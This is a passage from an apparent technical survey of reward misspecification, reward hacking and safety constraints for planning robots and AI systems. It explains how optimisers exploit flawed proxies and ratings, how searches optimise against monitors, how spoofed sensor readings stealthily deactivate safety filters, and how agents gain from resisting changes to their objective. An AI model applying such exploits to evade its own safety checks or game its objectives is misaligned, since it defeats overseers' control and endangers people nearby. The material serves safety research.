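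An attacker can exploit the timetable because it is a conditioning input. While the timetable guarantees 30 minutes of maintenance, the owner loses only 0.25 a day from the omission, and testers may never notice it. An attacker who changes the entry to 36 seconds raises that loss to 3.80 a day without touching the objective, the world model or the camera.

More generally, let *T*(*a*; *x*) be the true cost of plan *a* in situation *x*. The loss from optimising the proxy is

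$$L(x) = T\big(a_{\text{proxy}}(x); x\big) - \min_a T(a; x).$$

Ordinary testing measures the average of *L*, whereas an attacker looks for the highest value they can bring about. Suppose a delivery robot's objective omits damage to property, and something fragile worth €200 stands on its shortest path once in 1,000 trips. The omission then costs an average of €0.20 per trip. An attacker who puts a €200 tray of glasses there every time raises the average to €200.

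*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a similar dependence on the input in language models trained on human preferences. It writes the learned reward as

$$r = \alpha q + (1-\alpha)s,$$

where *q* is the true acceptability of an output, *s* is a spurious feature that the preference data happened to reward, and α measures how well the reward matches what people want. How much the spurious part distorts the output generally depends on the prompt. A system that simply picks the higher-scoring of two outputs picks the worse one if its advantage in *s* is more than α/(1 − α) times its disadvantage in *q*. At α = 0.9, that factor is nine.

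### The omitted-attribute theorem

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved that in a broad class of worlds, optimising *any* incomplete objective for long enough does unlimited damage. They describe the world by *L* attributes that people care about, and make these assumptions:

- People's utility *U* is continuous and rises with every attribute.
- Only states with *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 are possible, where *C* is continuous and also rises with every attribute, so the attributes compete for limited resources.
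- Each attribute has a minimum value.
- The proxy covers fewer than *L* attributes, and is continuous and rises with each one it covers.
- The robot keeps improving the proxy towards its highest possible value, and nobody changes the proxy.

The theorem also needs a condition on how *U* and *C* fit together. For every level *u*, the set of states with

$$C(s) \le 0 \quad \text{and} \quad U(s) \ge u$$

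has to be compact, which here means closed and bounded. Loosely, moving far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable. Then for any level *u*, however low, full optimisation of the proxy takes utility down to *u* or below, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that without compactness some incomplete proxy escapes this fate.

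The proof starts from the state with the highest proxy value among all possible states with utility of at least *u*. Slightly lowering an attribute that the proxy omits frees resources to raise one that it includes, so another possible state has a higher proxy value. That state must have utility below *u*, because the first state had the highest proxy value of all those with utility of at least *u*. A robot that keeps optimising the proxy therefore ends up below *u*.

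The brake example meets the conditions when its attributes are the logarithms of the hours. No logarithm can exceed ln 3, so none can fall below *u* − 2 ln 3 while the total stays at *u* or more. Diminishing returns often produce these conditions. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a recommender system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. When the proxy included only revenue and engagement quality, true utility rose, levelled off and then fell. Every other pair of attributes also led to a loss in the end.

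The theorem matters most for open-ended objectives such as output or profit, which a system can always improve a little by taking resources from something else. A planner that pushes a block to a mark gains nothing by continuing once the block is there. It can still do damage while moving the block, but the theorem doesn't imply that this damage will be unlimited.

### When a proxy is safe to optimise

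Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy can never lead its optimiser astray. Let *J*₁(π) be the true value of policy π and *J*₂(π) its value under the proxy. They call the pair hackable if there are two policies π and π′ for which

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

When a proxy objective is hackable, switching to a policy that scores higher on it can lower the true value. An unhackable proxy may give the same score to policies of different true value, but it never scores a worse policy above a better one.

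Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If each room is truly worth 1 and the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is unhackable. If it rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. Changing the true value of one room can also make a proxy hackable. A proxy that rewards all three rooms equally is unhackable when their true values are 1, 1.5 and 2, but hackable when they are 1, 1.5 and 3, because the kitchen alone is then worth more than the other two rooms together, but the proxy ranks it below them.

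Skalse and colleagues prove that almost every proxy can be hacked when an agent may choose actions at random with any probabilities. The only exceptions are when the proxy and the true objective rank all policies identically, or when one of them gives every policy the same value. To see why, suppose policies A and B have equal value under the proxy, but A is truly better. Mixing a tiny share of a policy that the proxy ranks higher into B puts B ahead under the proxy, while A remains truly better. If the proxy ranks no policy higher, mixing a tiny share of a lower-ranked policy into A has the same effect.

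A planner that always picks one plan from a finite list is better off, because a useful unhackable proxy exists for any finite set of policies in which at least two behave differently. But unhackability is defined for one environment at a time, and an attacker can change the environment. Suppose the cleaning robot has time for only one room and its proxy leaves out the kitchen. Normally this does no harm, because every room is worth 1. If the attacker floods the kitchen, cleaning it may be worth 3, but the robot will still clean the attic or the bedroom.

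Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, because it counts a proxy as hackable even if the only misranked policies are ones no search would find. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a more practical definition based on a reference policy, such as the system's existing behaviour. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under that policy, and it is hackable if fully optimising it gives a worse true result than the reference policy. For example, a proxy is hackable if optimising it makes a robot cut its usual hour of maintenance to 36 seconds, which lowers true utility from 0 to −3.80.

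### More capable agents, worse results

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether better optimisers do more damage with a flawed objective. They wrote nine proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting restrictions during the COVID-19 pandemic, dosing insulin and playing the video game Riverraid. They trained agents of different sizes on each proxy, then measured the true reward.

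In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as agents became more capable, and in four of those the fall was sudden. In one traffic task, the designers wanted short journeys, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Agents with small networks merged the automated cars onto a highway, which slightly slowed the traffic already there. Agents with larger networks stopped the merging cars completely. Average speed rose because most cars were already on the highway, but the passengers in the stopped cars made no progress.

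The true reward fell in one of the four cases where the proxy gave the right considerations the wrong weights, and in four of the five where it measured the wrong thing, left something out or covered only part of the road network. This suggests that omissions are worse than poorly chosen weights, but the evidence is weak because there were so few cases. The proxy and true rewards were also positively correlated in most cases, even for agents that exploited the difference between them, so a good correlation in testing is weak evidence that a proxy is safe.

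Two of the five falls depend on a debatable choice of true reward. In the insulin task, larger networks lowered the patient's medical risk but used more insulin, which Pan and colleagues counted as a failure for a patient who wants the cheapest treatment. In the pandemic task, they counted early restrictions as politically damaging. All the agents were also trained policies, so the experiments show the effect of training larger networks, not of searching deeper at run time. Deeper search would make the parcel robot worse, but it made KataGo harder to beat because KataGo's objective was correct.

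*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) qualifies the result. It proves, under its assumptions, that a proxy repaired with feedback is no longer hackable relative to the reference policy, so greater capability is not harmful in itself. Much of the recent experimental evidence on reward hacking comes from language-model agents, which raise further issues.

### Byrnes's objection to the intrinsic cost

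Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that nobody knows what to write in the hard-wired intrinsic cost on which LeCun's architecture relies for safety.

He objects partly to the basic drives that LeCun suggests, such as pain, hunger and curiosity. An agent that optimises strongly for almost any such drive will score better if it keeps itself running, acquires resources and prevents people from changing its objective. Removing those drives would not be enough, because a useful goal such as designing a better solar cell creates the same incentives. Curiosity may also be necessary for learning.

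Byrnes's main concern is the terms that are supposed to make the agent treat people well. LeCun describes them only briefly, so Byrnes guesses at a design in which people rate video frames for signs of human well-being, a network learns to predict the ratings, and the designers freeze that network inside the cost module. He argues that the network's scores are reliable only for scenes like those it learned from, while the planner searches for whatever scores best. For example, a scene of sedated people thanking the robot for more drugs might score extremely well, though Byrnes does not predict that exact outcome. The critic, which predicts future intrinsic cost, has the same weakness.

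A frozen cost module can also stop measuring what it originally measured. If it reads latent states and the encoder keeps learning, the same latent values can come to represent something different, even though the cost function itself has not changed.

Byrnes's objection is much stronger against learned terms for something as broad as human welfare than against a cap on motor speed. He considers the problem unsolved but not hopeless. He guesses that the corresponding part of the human brain would fit into hundreds or perhaps a few thousand lines of code, although nobody knows what those lines are. He thinks developers should find an answer before they build such a system.

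### Plans that fool the rating

Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, makes a more general argument about systems in which one part proposes plans and another rates them. Suppose the aim is to produce diamonds, and a model estimates how many diamonds each plan would yield. The planner searches for the plan with the highest *estimate*. A plan can score well either by producing many diamonds or by making the model overestimate the yield, and if the search covers every possible plan, some of the second kind will almost certainly score higher. The search itself favours plans that the model overrates, so no outside attacker is needed.

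As with errors in a world model, a wider search is more likely to find a plan that exploits errors in the rating. If one plan in ten million is overrated enough to be chosen, a planner that tries 9,000 random plans will find such a plan about 0.09% of the time, and one that tries 100 million will almost always find one. An outside attacker can also create such a plan, for example by displaying a pattern that the rating network mistakes for diamonds.

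Turner instead proposes an agent whose values guide which plans it considers, rather than serving as a score to maximise. Such an agent would generate a few sensible plans and, if it understood its own weaknesses, avoid situations that distort its judgement. Critics reply that something still has to select those few plans, and that training may give the agent values slightly different from the intended ones. They also argue that on a new task, without demonstrations or unlimited practice, searching for plans that a learned rating scores highly may be the only way to find a good one.

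*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that a system is more likely to exploit a helper model when it is optimising for that model's output than when its goal is largely independent of that output. This favours checking the finished plan with a separate monitor that does not contribute to the score. But if the planner searches again after every rejection, it is optimising against the monitor as well.

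### Rules, iteration and LeCun's answers

LeCun replies to such worries that guardrails can be simple and that engineers will improve them over time. The parcel robot shows that even a crude rule can be effective. A hard requirement of 30 minutes' maintenance, half the best amount, limits the owner's loss to 0.25 without anyone having to write down the owner's full utility. But somebody has to realise that maintenance matters before they can write such a rule.

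One commenter on *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* concludes from a 2019 debate between LeCun and the computer scientist Stuart Russell that LeCun does not try to specify human values completely, and relies instead on safeguards that let people recover when a system behaves badly. The commentary itself favours explicit planning in one respect, because people who can decode the latent states could check a plan for catastrophes before the system carries it out. Other commenters doubt that anyone will be able to decode the states well enough. The commentary also expects safety work to resemble the testing of self-driving cars, and cites a rule of thumb that each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99.9% to 99.99%, costs ten times as much.

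Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give iteration some mathematical support. In their interactive model, a person repeatedly replaces the proxy with one that covers the attributes that currently matter most. They measure this by the sensitivity of each attribute,

$$\frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i},$$

which is the utility gained per unit of resources. In the parcel robot's original terms, the sensitivity is 1/*x*ᵢ. When maintenance has fallen to half an hour and each of the other jobs takes 1.25 hours, the sensitivities are 2 for maintenance and 0.8 for the others, so the owner should add maintenance to the proxy.

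Each round of this procedure is guaranteed to improve matters if the robot changes the world slowly compared with the time between corrections and wastes no resources. If the robot might waste resources, the best guarantee comes from switching it off immediately. The person must also know which attributes currently matter most. Iteration works better against accidents than against deliberate attacks, because an attacker can break these conditions by hiding the damage or suddenly changing the situation between corrections. Similarly, each repair to KataGo stopped the known attack, but researchers then found another.

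### Treating the objective as evidence

In 2017 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed inverse reward design, in which the system treats its written objective as evidence of what the designers want. They reasoned that designers choose an objective because it produces good behaviour in the situations they have in mind, so it reveals little about other situations. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{written}) \propto P(\text{written} \mid \text{true})\, P(\text{true}).$$

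Suppose designers tested a delivery robot only on dry pavements, and its objective doesn't mention wet concrete. The true penalty for driving through wet concrete might be 0 or 10. Both values fit the written objective equally well because no test involved concrete, so the robot should keep its prior probabilities. If it assigns a probability of 0.3 to the penalty of 10, the expected penalty is 3, and a shortcut through the concrete that reduces other penalties by 4 still looks worthwhile. A robot that plans for the worst plausible penalty goes round the concrete instead.

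This caution protects against omitted features that the system can represent, but not against features missing from its model. It also makes the robot avoid harmless things it has never seen before, so an attacker could stop it with an unfamiliar object. The original demonstration was small; Pan and colleagues describe it as a navigation task on a ten-by-ten grid with a faulty sensor reading.

The system can also ask the user questions to find out what they meant. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) treats misspecification in planning as a mismatch between what the user expects and what the agent does, which can arise, for example, from the user's false beliefs about the agent. Its method uses these possible causes to choose the questions. Answering them takes the user's time, and they help only if the user can answer correctly.

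### Staying close to known behaviour

Another remedy is to penalise departures from behaviour that people already trust. Developers of language models commonly use a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D(\pi \| \pi_0) = \sum_a \pi(a) \ln \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)},$$

where π₀ is the original policy and π the new one. The divergence is zero if the two are identical. A small value guarantees that no outcome becomes much more likely, since its probability can rise by at most √(*D*/2). With *D* = 0.02, that is 10 percentage points.

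*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that a KL-divergence penalty does not prevent a system from obtaining a very high proxy reward without doing anything useful. The proxy is *U* = *V* + *X*, where *V* is the true utility and *X* is the error. The result depends on how often extreme errors occur. As errors increase in size, they become rarer at least exponentially fast in a light-tailed distribution, such as the Gaussian, but more slowly in a heavy-tailed one.

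Suppose the error has a heavy tail, exceeding *t* with probability *t*⁻³. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion cases. A policy that produces them 1% of the time instead raises its average reward by at least about 10, with a KL divergence of 0.15. A policy that produces errors above a million once in 100,000 cases raises the average by at least as much, with a divergence of 0.0003. The reward can therefore rise by any amount while the divergence shrinks towards zero. Nearly all of the policy's behaviour stays the same, so the true utility hardly improves if it is light-tailed. If the error had an exponential tail instead, a gain of 10 would require a divergence of about 10 under either policy.

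If *V* and *X* are both light-tailed and independent, and *V* has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty eventually produces as much true utility as one wants. This result depends on independence. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true utility, yet selecting ever higher proxy scores brings the true utility back to zero. The proxy in their example is noisy only for mediocre outcomes, so the highest scores go to mediocre outcomes with large positive errors.

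The result also applies to planners, because Kwa and colleagues also studied keeping only outcomes whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, much as the cross-entropy method does. When *V* and *X* are independent Gaussians with equal variance, each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of true utility on average. When the error is sufficiently heavy-tailed, raising the threshold eventually brings no improvement over an average outcome. This result describes wasted optimisation rather than disaster, despite the name "catastrophic Goodhart". The loss is worse for the parcel robot, because a higher proxy score directly reduces maintenance.

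Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models for language and found that most of the evidence suggested light tails. They also searched for high-scoring nonsense and found nothing that would make the exploit worthwhile. However, they think the errors are probably not independent of true utility, and they did not test the cost functions of robot planners.

A penalty on actions can also miss important differences, because one unusual turn of the wheel can put a car in a very different place. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore proposed penalising changes in how often the system visits each state. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a stricter version in which the robot must leave every attribute outside its proxy unchanged. A suitable proxy then matches the true utility exactly, but the designers need a way to protect attributes they may not have thought of.

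### Quantilisation

Jessica Taylor's proposal of 2016, quantilisation, limits how hard the system optimises. A quantiliser starts from a trusted distribution over plans, π₀. It ranks the plans by proxy score and picks one at random from the best fraction *q*, such as the best 1%, instead of taking the single best plan. No plan then becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as before, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantiliser}}[c] \le \frac{1}{q}\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[c]$$

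for any cost *c* that is never negative. This holds even if nobody has thought of *c*, which makes it an unusually good guarantee against omissions. If one trusted plan in a million is harmful, a quantiliser with *q* = 0.01 picks a harmful plan at most once in 10,000 times, whereas a maximiser might pick one every time.

The quantiliser loses performance because it will usually pass over the best plan. The risk also accumulates, and after 1,000 such choices the chance of at least one harmful plan could be nearly 10%. The cross-entropy method also samples plans, but it selects repeatedly, so it does not provide the same protection. If 30 rounds each kept the best tenth and sampled only from that part of the distribution, the final plans would come from the top 10⁻³⁰ of the original distribution, and the bound would no longer limit the risk.

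A quantiliser's safety guarantee depends on the trusted distribution being safe in the situation at hand. If an attacker changes the surroundings so that one in 100 plans drawn from that distribution is harmful, a quantiliser with *q* = 0.01 no longer offers any guarantee.

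## Whether safety constraints hold under attack

Quantilisation makes unforeseen harm unlikely, while a hard constraint rules out one stated kind of harm completely. LeCun's claim of safety by construction relies on hard constraints. An attacker cannot get a harmful plan past these constraints by making it more rewarding, but may do so by falsifying what the planner uses to check whether the plan meets them.

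### Penalties and hard constraints

A penalty can work as well as a hard constraint, but only up to a point. Suppose a robot should stay at least two metres from a person, and its goal lies *g* metres beyond that limit. The task cost is the squared distance to the goal, and the penalty is λ for every metre by which the robot oversteps. If it oversteps by *u* metres, the total cost is

$$(g-u)^2 + \lambda u, \qquad \text{which is lowest at} \qquad u = \max\!\big(0,\; g - \lambda/2\big).$$

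With λ = 100, the robot stops exactly at the limit for every goal up to 50 metres beyond it. With a goal 52 metres beyond, the robot oversteps the limit by two metres and reaches the person. A penalty on the square of the violation, like the one on the robot in the narrow corridor, is weaker still, because the robot oversteps slightly even when the goal is just beyond the limit.

In working controllers, penalties and hard constraints are harder to tell apart. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, note that engineers often add a slack variable to a safety constraint. The solver then always finds an answer, but the constraint becomes a large penalty that the controller can accept, even if the designers still call it a constraint.

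### When no plan is permissible

If the constraints have no slack, every available plan may break at least one of them, so designers have to decide in advance what the planner does in that case. It can follow the rest of the last plan that met the constraints, which works for a few steps but relies on old observations. It can also drop its least important rules first. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a "rulebook" for self-driving cars that ranks rules by priority in this way.

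The third option is a fallback, usually stopping. That suits a slow warehouse robot, but not a car on a motorway. Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, 25 metres apart. If the front car brakes as hard as it can and the rear car brakes equally hard one second later, the rear car travels 30 metres further and hits the front one. Dalrymple and colleagues make the same point about switching off a car's controller while the car is in use. They recommend a trustworthy backup system that can bring the car to a safe state, with a smaller set of core rules for abnormal situations.

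An attacker can trigger the fallback when they choose by making every plan impermissible, much as harmless roadside boxes made self-driving software stop the vehicle. A fallback that pulls over must also detect whether the hard shoulder is clear, so it can fail for the same reason as the planner if both use the same camera.

### Control barrier functions

A rule that only forbids crossing a limit can take effect too late, because a fast robot may be unable to stop in time. Control barrier functions address this by restricting how quickly a system may approach the limit. Designers choose a function *h* that is positive where the system is safe and zero at the limit, and every action must satisfy

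$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h,$$

where α is a positive constant. The closer the system is to the limit, the more slowly it may approach. If the condition always holds, *h* can never fall faster than

$$h(t) = h(0)\,e^{-\alpha t},$$

which never reaches zero. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the idea to work on dynamical systems in the 1940s and set out the general theorem. Under mild smoothness conditions, any controller that satisfies the inequality keeps the system in the safe set.

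Engineers usually apply the condition through a safety filter, which takes the action another controller proposes and finds the nearest permissible one:

$$u_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_u \|u - u_{\text{proposed}}\|^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h.$$

The proposing controller can be a planner, a neural network or a person, because the guarantee does not depend on it.

For the two-metre limit, let *h* = *d* − 2, where *d* is the distance to a person who is standing still, and let α be 1 per second. A robot approaching at speed *v* reduces *h* at the rate *v*, so the filter requires

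$$v \le d - 2.$$

The robot may approach at up to 1 metre per second when it is 3 metres away, but only up to 0.5 metres per second at 2.5 metres. If something pushes it to 1.5 metres, the filter makes it back away at at least 0.5 metres per second.

If an attacker makes the three-metre distance look like six, the filter allows 4 metres per second. A robot that moves as fast as the filter allows crosses the limit within about 0.3 seconds. If every later reading is also three metres too long, the robot slows down but still reaches the person after 1.4 seconds, at 1 metre per second. Every action satisfies the inequality because the filter checks it against the false distance.

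### A margin for measurement error

Dean and colleagues extend the condition to cover imperfect measurements. If the reading is never off by more than ε, the filter can require the action to be safe for every distance consistent with that reading. In the example this means

$$v \le \hat d - \varepsilon - 2,$$

where *d̂* is the measured distance. The true distance is at least *d̂* − ε, so the original guarantee holds again. The table shows the effect on a robot that approaches as fast as the filter permits, with and without a spoof that adds three metres to every reading.

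| Assumed maximum error | Speed allowed at a reading of 6 m | Distance it approaches, spoofed | Distance it approaches, not spoofed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 4 m/s | Contact | 2 m |
| 0.5 m | 3.5 m/s | Contact | 2.5 m |
| 2 m | 2 m/s | 1 m | 4 m |
| 3 m | 1 m/s | 2 m | 5 m |

If a robot must stay two metres from people, adding a three-metre margin fully protects that distance against errors of up to three metres. A larger error reduces the two metres by the amount above three. The margin also makes the robot less useful to its owner every day, because it stays five metres away from everybody even when nobody is attacking it.

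Dean and colleagues, who tested their method on a simulated Segway, suggest estimating from data how large a learned perception system's error can be. Their theory assumes that the true state fully determines each measurement. An attacked image breaks this assumption because it also depends on the attacker's changes. A bound estimated from ordinary images can therefore be much too small, just as random noise did not show how far a deliberate perturbation could move *LeWorldModel*'s latent state.

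### Small errors that accumulate

Many control systems combine their sensor readings into a running estimate and raise an alarm when a reading differs too much from the expected one. The alarm should limit an attacker to small errors, but Arnström and Teixeira (2024) showed in *Stealthy Deactivation of Safety Filters* how such errors can add up.

In the distance example, the estimate changes according to

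$$\frac{d\hat d}{dt} = -v + K(y - \hat d),$$

where *y* is the reading and *K* determines how strongly the system corrects its estimate. Suppose the alarm goes off when a reading is more than δ from the estimate. The attacker replaces each reading with *d̂* + δ, which is always just small enough to pass. The true distance no longer affects the estimate at all, and the error grows at the rate *K*δ. With δ = 1 centimetre and *K* = 10 per second, that is 10 centimetres per second. After 20 seconds the estimate is two metres too long, although no reading was ever more than a centimetre from what the system expected. A fixed safety margin only delays the failure.

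For systems with several variables, Arnström and Teixeira derived the false reading that increases the apparent safety margin fastest. The attacker must know the current estimate, the correction strength and the alarm threshold. They demonstrated the attack in simulation with a controller that constantly pushed towards the limit. Deactivating a filter causes harm only if the controller also proposes something dangerous, which a planner may do unprompted if its goal lies beyond the limit. Their follow-up, *Data-Driven and Stealthy Deactivation of Safety Filters* (2024), estimates the safe region from data, so the attacker needs less prior knowledge of the system.

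Arnström and Teixeira also propose a detector that uses the direction of the differences instead of their size. Random noise pushes the estimate towards safety about as often as towards danger, but the attack always pushes it in the same direction. The detector averages the direction over time and raises an alarm when the average is too one-sided. An attacker who knew the threshold could push less often, which would slow the attack but not prevent it.

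#### Planning for every plausible state

*Secure Safety Filter* (Tan, Sundar and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that assumes an attacker controls up to a fixed number of a drone's measurements, but doesn't know which ones. With eight measurements and at most one false, the filter examines all eight groups of seven. It checks whether a single possible movement of the drone could explain the recent readings in each group, allowing for a known amount of noise. It then permits only actions that are safe in every state consistent with at least one group that passes. If two sensor readings place a person at three metres and six metres, and either could be false, the drone has to assume three.

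One experiment tested an ordinary safety filter and a secure one on a real drone inside a square six metres wide. With the ordinary filter, the drone left the square when one position reading was fixed at 2.5 metres, shifted by 1.5 metres or reduced to a quarter of its value. Random noise did not have this effect. With the secure filter, the drone returned to the square and stayed there under all four attacks.

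The conditions favoured the defence because the two sets of readings were copies of the same signal, and the attacker changed one copy in software, using simple distortions not designed to defeat the new filter. Other sensors may be harder to protect. *Barrier Certificate based Safe Control for LiDAR-based Systems under Sensor Faults* (2022) notes that researchers had already spoofed lidar but paid less attention to safe control when an attacker targets both lidar and the sensors that measure a robot's own motion.

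Tan and colleagues' guarantee also assumes that a permissible action always exists. If the remaining possibilities are that the drone is 20 centimetres outside the left edge of the square or the same distance outside the right, the barrier condition requires it to move right and left at once. Their drone switches to zero velocity in such cases, which is reasonable for an aircraft that can hover. They acknowledge that under some attacks no action removes the risk.

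### Why optimal policies are easy to push over the limit

A robot that stops exactly at its limit has no room for error, and optimisation tends to produce this kind of behaviour. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, studied the problem for policies that an agent learns by maximising reward while keeping the expected cost of violations below a limit κ:

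$$\max_\pi V_r(\pi) \quad \text{such that} \quad V_c(\pi) \le \kappa.$$

They call a policy tempting if it earns more reward than the best permissible one. Every tempting policy breaks the limit, since otherwise it would itself be the best permissible policy. They also prove that if tempting policies exist and the agent can switch between policies at random, the optimal policy uses up its whole cost allowance. Suppose the allowance is 10, the agent's policy costs 5, and a tempting policy costs 55. By following the tempting policy in one episode out of ten, the agent would earn more reward at an average cost of

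$$0.9 \times 5 + 0.1 \times 55 = 10.$$

An optimal policy uses its full safety allowance, so it exceeds the limit if an attacker makes it use any more.

An attacker can choose the false observation that leads the agent to the action with the highest expected reward. If the agent then earns more than the best policy that satisfies the safety constraint, it must be breaking the constraint. An owner who monitors only task performance would see an improvement. Liu and colleagues tested this attack and another that directly maximises the cost of violations. Both need access to the policy and to networks that estimate its future reward or cost.

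In the simulations, a car, a drone and a four-legged robot called Ant either travelled between two boundaries under a speed limit or circled inside a restricted area. The table shows the results of the reward-maximising attack on ordinary policies and on policies trained to resist it. Each value is an average over five policies and 50 episodes per policy.

| Task | Reward, no attack | Reward, attack | Violation cost, no attack | Violation cost, attack | Defended: reward, no attack | Defended: violation cost, attack |
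|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, run | 561 | 625 | 0.2 | 184.1 | 498 | 0.04 |
| Drone, run | 346 | 359 | 0.0 | 78.8 | 226 | 6.6 |
| Ant, run | 703 | 714 | 1.3 | 120.7 | 596 | 1.6 |
| Car, circle | 447 | 296 | 1.3 | 89.2 | 275 | 1.7 |
| Drone, circle | 707 | 122 | 4.6 | 20.0 | 358 | 2.4 |
| Ant, circle | 187 | 232 | 4.5 | 80.6 | 123 | 3.0 |

Violations rose sharply in every task, and reward rose with them in four of the six. In the other two, reward fell, which would have warned the owner. An older attack by Zhang and colleagues, which changes the agent's actions as much as possible, reduced reward but was poor at causing violations. An agent that performs badly may stay away from dangerous areas, so testing a system against attacks that degrade its performance gives little evidence of whether it will stay safe.

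The defence trains the agent on observations that the attacker has falsified. It nearly eliminated violations in some tasks, but reduced the reward the agent earned without an attack by 11% to 49%. Zhang and colleagues' training penalty, which had protected the simulated walker's score, did not help here. In the car's circle task, policies trained with it had a violation cost of 94 under the attack. Liu and colleagues used the same size of perturbation in training and testing, so their results do not show how well the defence works against larger ones.

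These agents had no hard constraint at run time. Training enforced the limit only on average over many episodes, using a penalty whose weight was adjusted along the way. The experiments therefore don't show how a planner that checks every plan would behave. But such a planner will also plan right up to its limit whenever the task rewards going further, and a small error in its observation is then enough to cause a violation.

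### Guardrails that have to be learned

A household robot can measure speed and distance with sensors, but it has no sensor for harm. To stop it from frightening a child or spilling something hot on somebody, designers would probably have to train a classifier on labelled examples to estimate the probability of harm. The planner could then reject any plan whose predicted states have a high estimated probability.

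A safety filter in latent space extends this over time. Let ℓ(*z*) be the classifier's output for latent state *z*, negative for failures and positive otherwise. A second network learns a value that satisfies

$$V(z) = \min\big\{\ell(z),\; \max_a V(\text{Pred}(z,a))\big\}.$$

*V*(*z*) is positive if the state is not a failure and some action leads to another state with a positive value. According to the model, the robot can then keep avoiding failure. The filter allows the planner's action if it leads to a state with a positive value, and otherwise substitutes the safest action it can find. It works like a barrier function for dangers that nobody can write as a formula, but its guarantee holds only if the encoder, predictor, classifier and value network are all correct.

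Unfamiliar scenes are a problem even without an attacker. The changed floor pattern in the Reacher tests would have distorted the input of any classifier that used *LeWorldModel*'s latent state, and AdaJEPA's latent state would have given a classifier little information about the angle of the red block. A filter could reject scenes in which it is uncertain, but disagreement between models, a common measure of uncertainty, gave almost no warning of obstacles in *The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap*. Rejecting unfamiliar scenes would also let an attacker stop the robot with a strange object.

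Deliberate attacks on a shared encoder are harder to resist. Suppose an attacker changes a dangerous scene's image so that its latent state *z*′ is within a distance *r* of the latent state of a safe scene, *z*ₛ. If the classifier's output changes by at most *L* per unit of distance, then

$$\ell(z') \ge \ell(z_s) - Lr.$$

The dangerous scene therefore looks almost as safe to the classifier as the safe one. Training a classifier to respond smoothly normally makes it more robust, but here a smoother response (a smaller *L*) helps the attacker, because the error happens before the classifier receives its input.

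Bhosikar and colleagues' goal-image attack is indirect evidence that an attack could also mislead a learned guardrail. Such a guardrail would have to read information from the latent state, and the attack misled a separate network that read the block's position from that state. Learned safety predictions also gave only limited protection to the driving systems that Bouzidi and colleagues attacked.

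If the guardrail had its own camera and encoder, an attacker would have to fool both systems at once. This helps most if the encoders make different mistakes. If they were trained on the same data, one perturbation might fool both. Designers can also rely less on learned components by setting a hard limit on speed or force, which reduces the damage from many accidents, including some that the classifier fails to recognise.

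### The case for proofs

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that highly capable or safety-critical AI needs quantitative guarantees, because tests can always miss a failure. Even a million miles of safe driving is good evidence only while other drivers continue to behave as they did during the test. A developer could also plant a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to find without knowing the trigger. The paper's 17 authors include Bengio and Stuart Russell. They call their proposal guaranteed safe AI and divide it into three parts:

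- A world model describes how the system's actions affect the world, including how uncertain the description is.
- A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model, or calculates an upper bound on the probability that it does not.

The proposal has much in common with LeCun's. Dalrymple and colleagues describe automated planners as potentially "self-verifying", because a planner can produce plans that both reach a goal and satisfy a formal specification. The two proposals differ mainly in how much they demand of each part. On Dalrymple and colleagues' 0-to-5 scale for world models, a trained simulator that nobody can inspect is at Level 1. Level 3 requires human experts to audit the whole model, and Level 4 requires a proof that the model is a sound simplification of physical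 laws. A JEPA belongs near the bottom of this scale. On their scale for specifications, one with learned components for human concepts, such as a harm classifier, is at Level 4 of 7.

#### Is an accurate enough world model possible?

One objection is that the world is too complex to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a guarantee can take the model's errors into account. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a plan that is safe according to the model is safe in reality with a probability of at least

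$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

over *n* steps. This requires a very good model. With ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, the guarantee is only 37%, and raising it to 99% requires an ε of about 0.00001. Under attack, ε also has to cover the worst case, not just ordinary use.

They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated dangerous plans must have an accurate model of the world, so such models must be possible. However, the people who have to audit an accurate model may not be able to understand it. The AI system needs to predict only the results of plans it intends to use, whereas a verifier has to cover everything that might go wrong. Less capable systems can also cause serious accidents.

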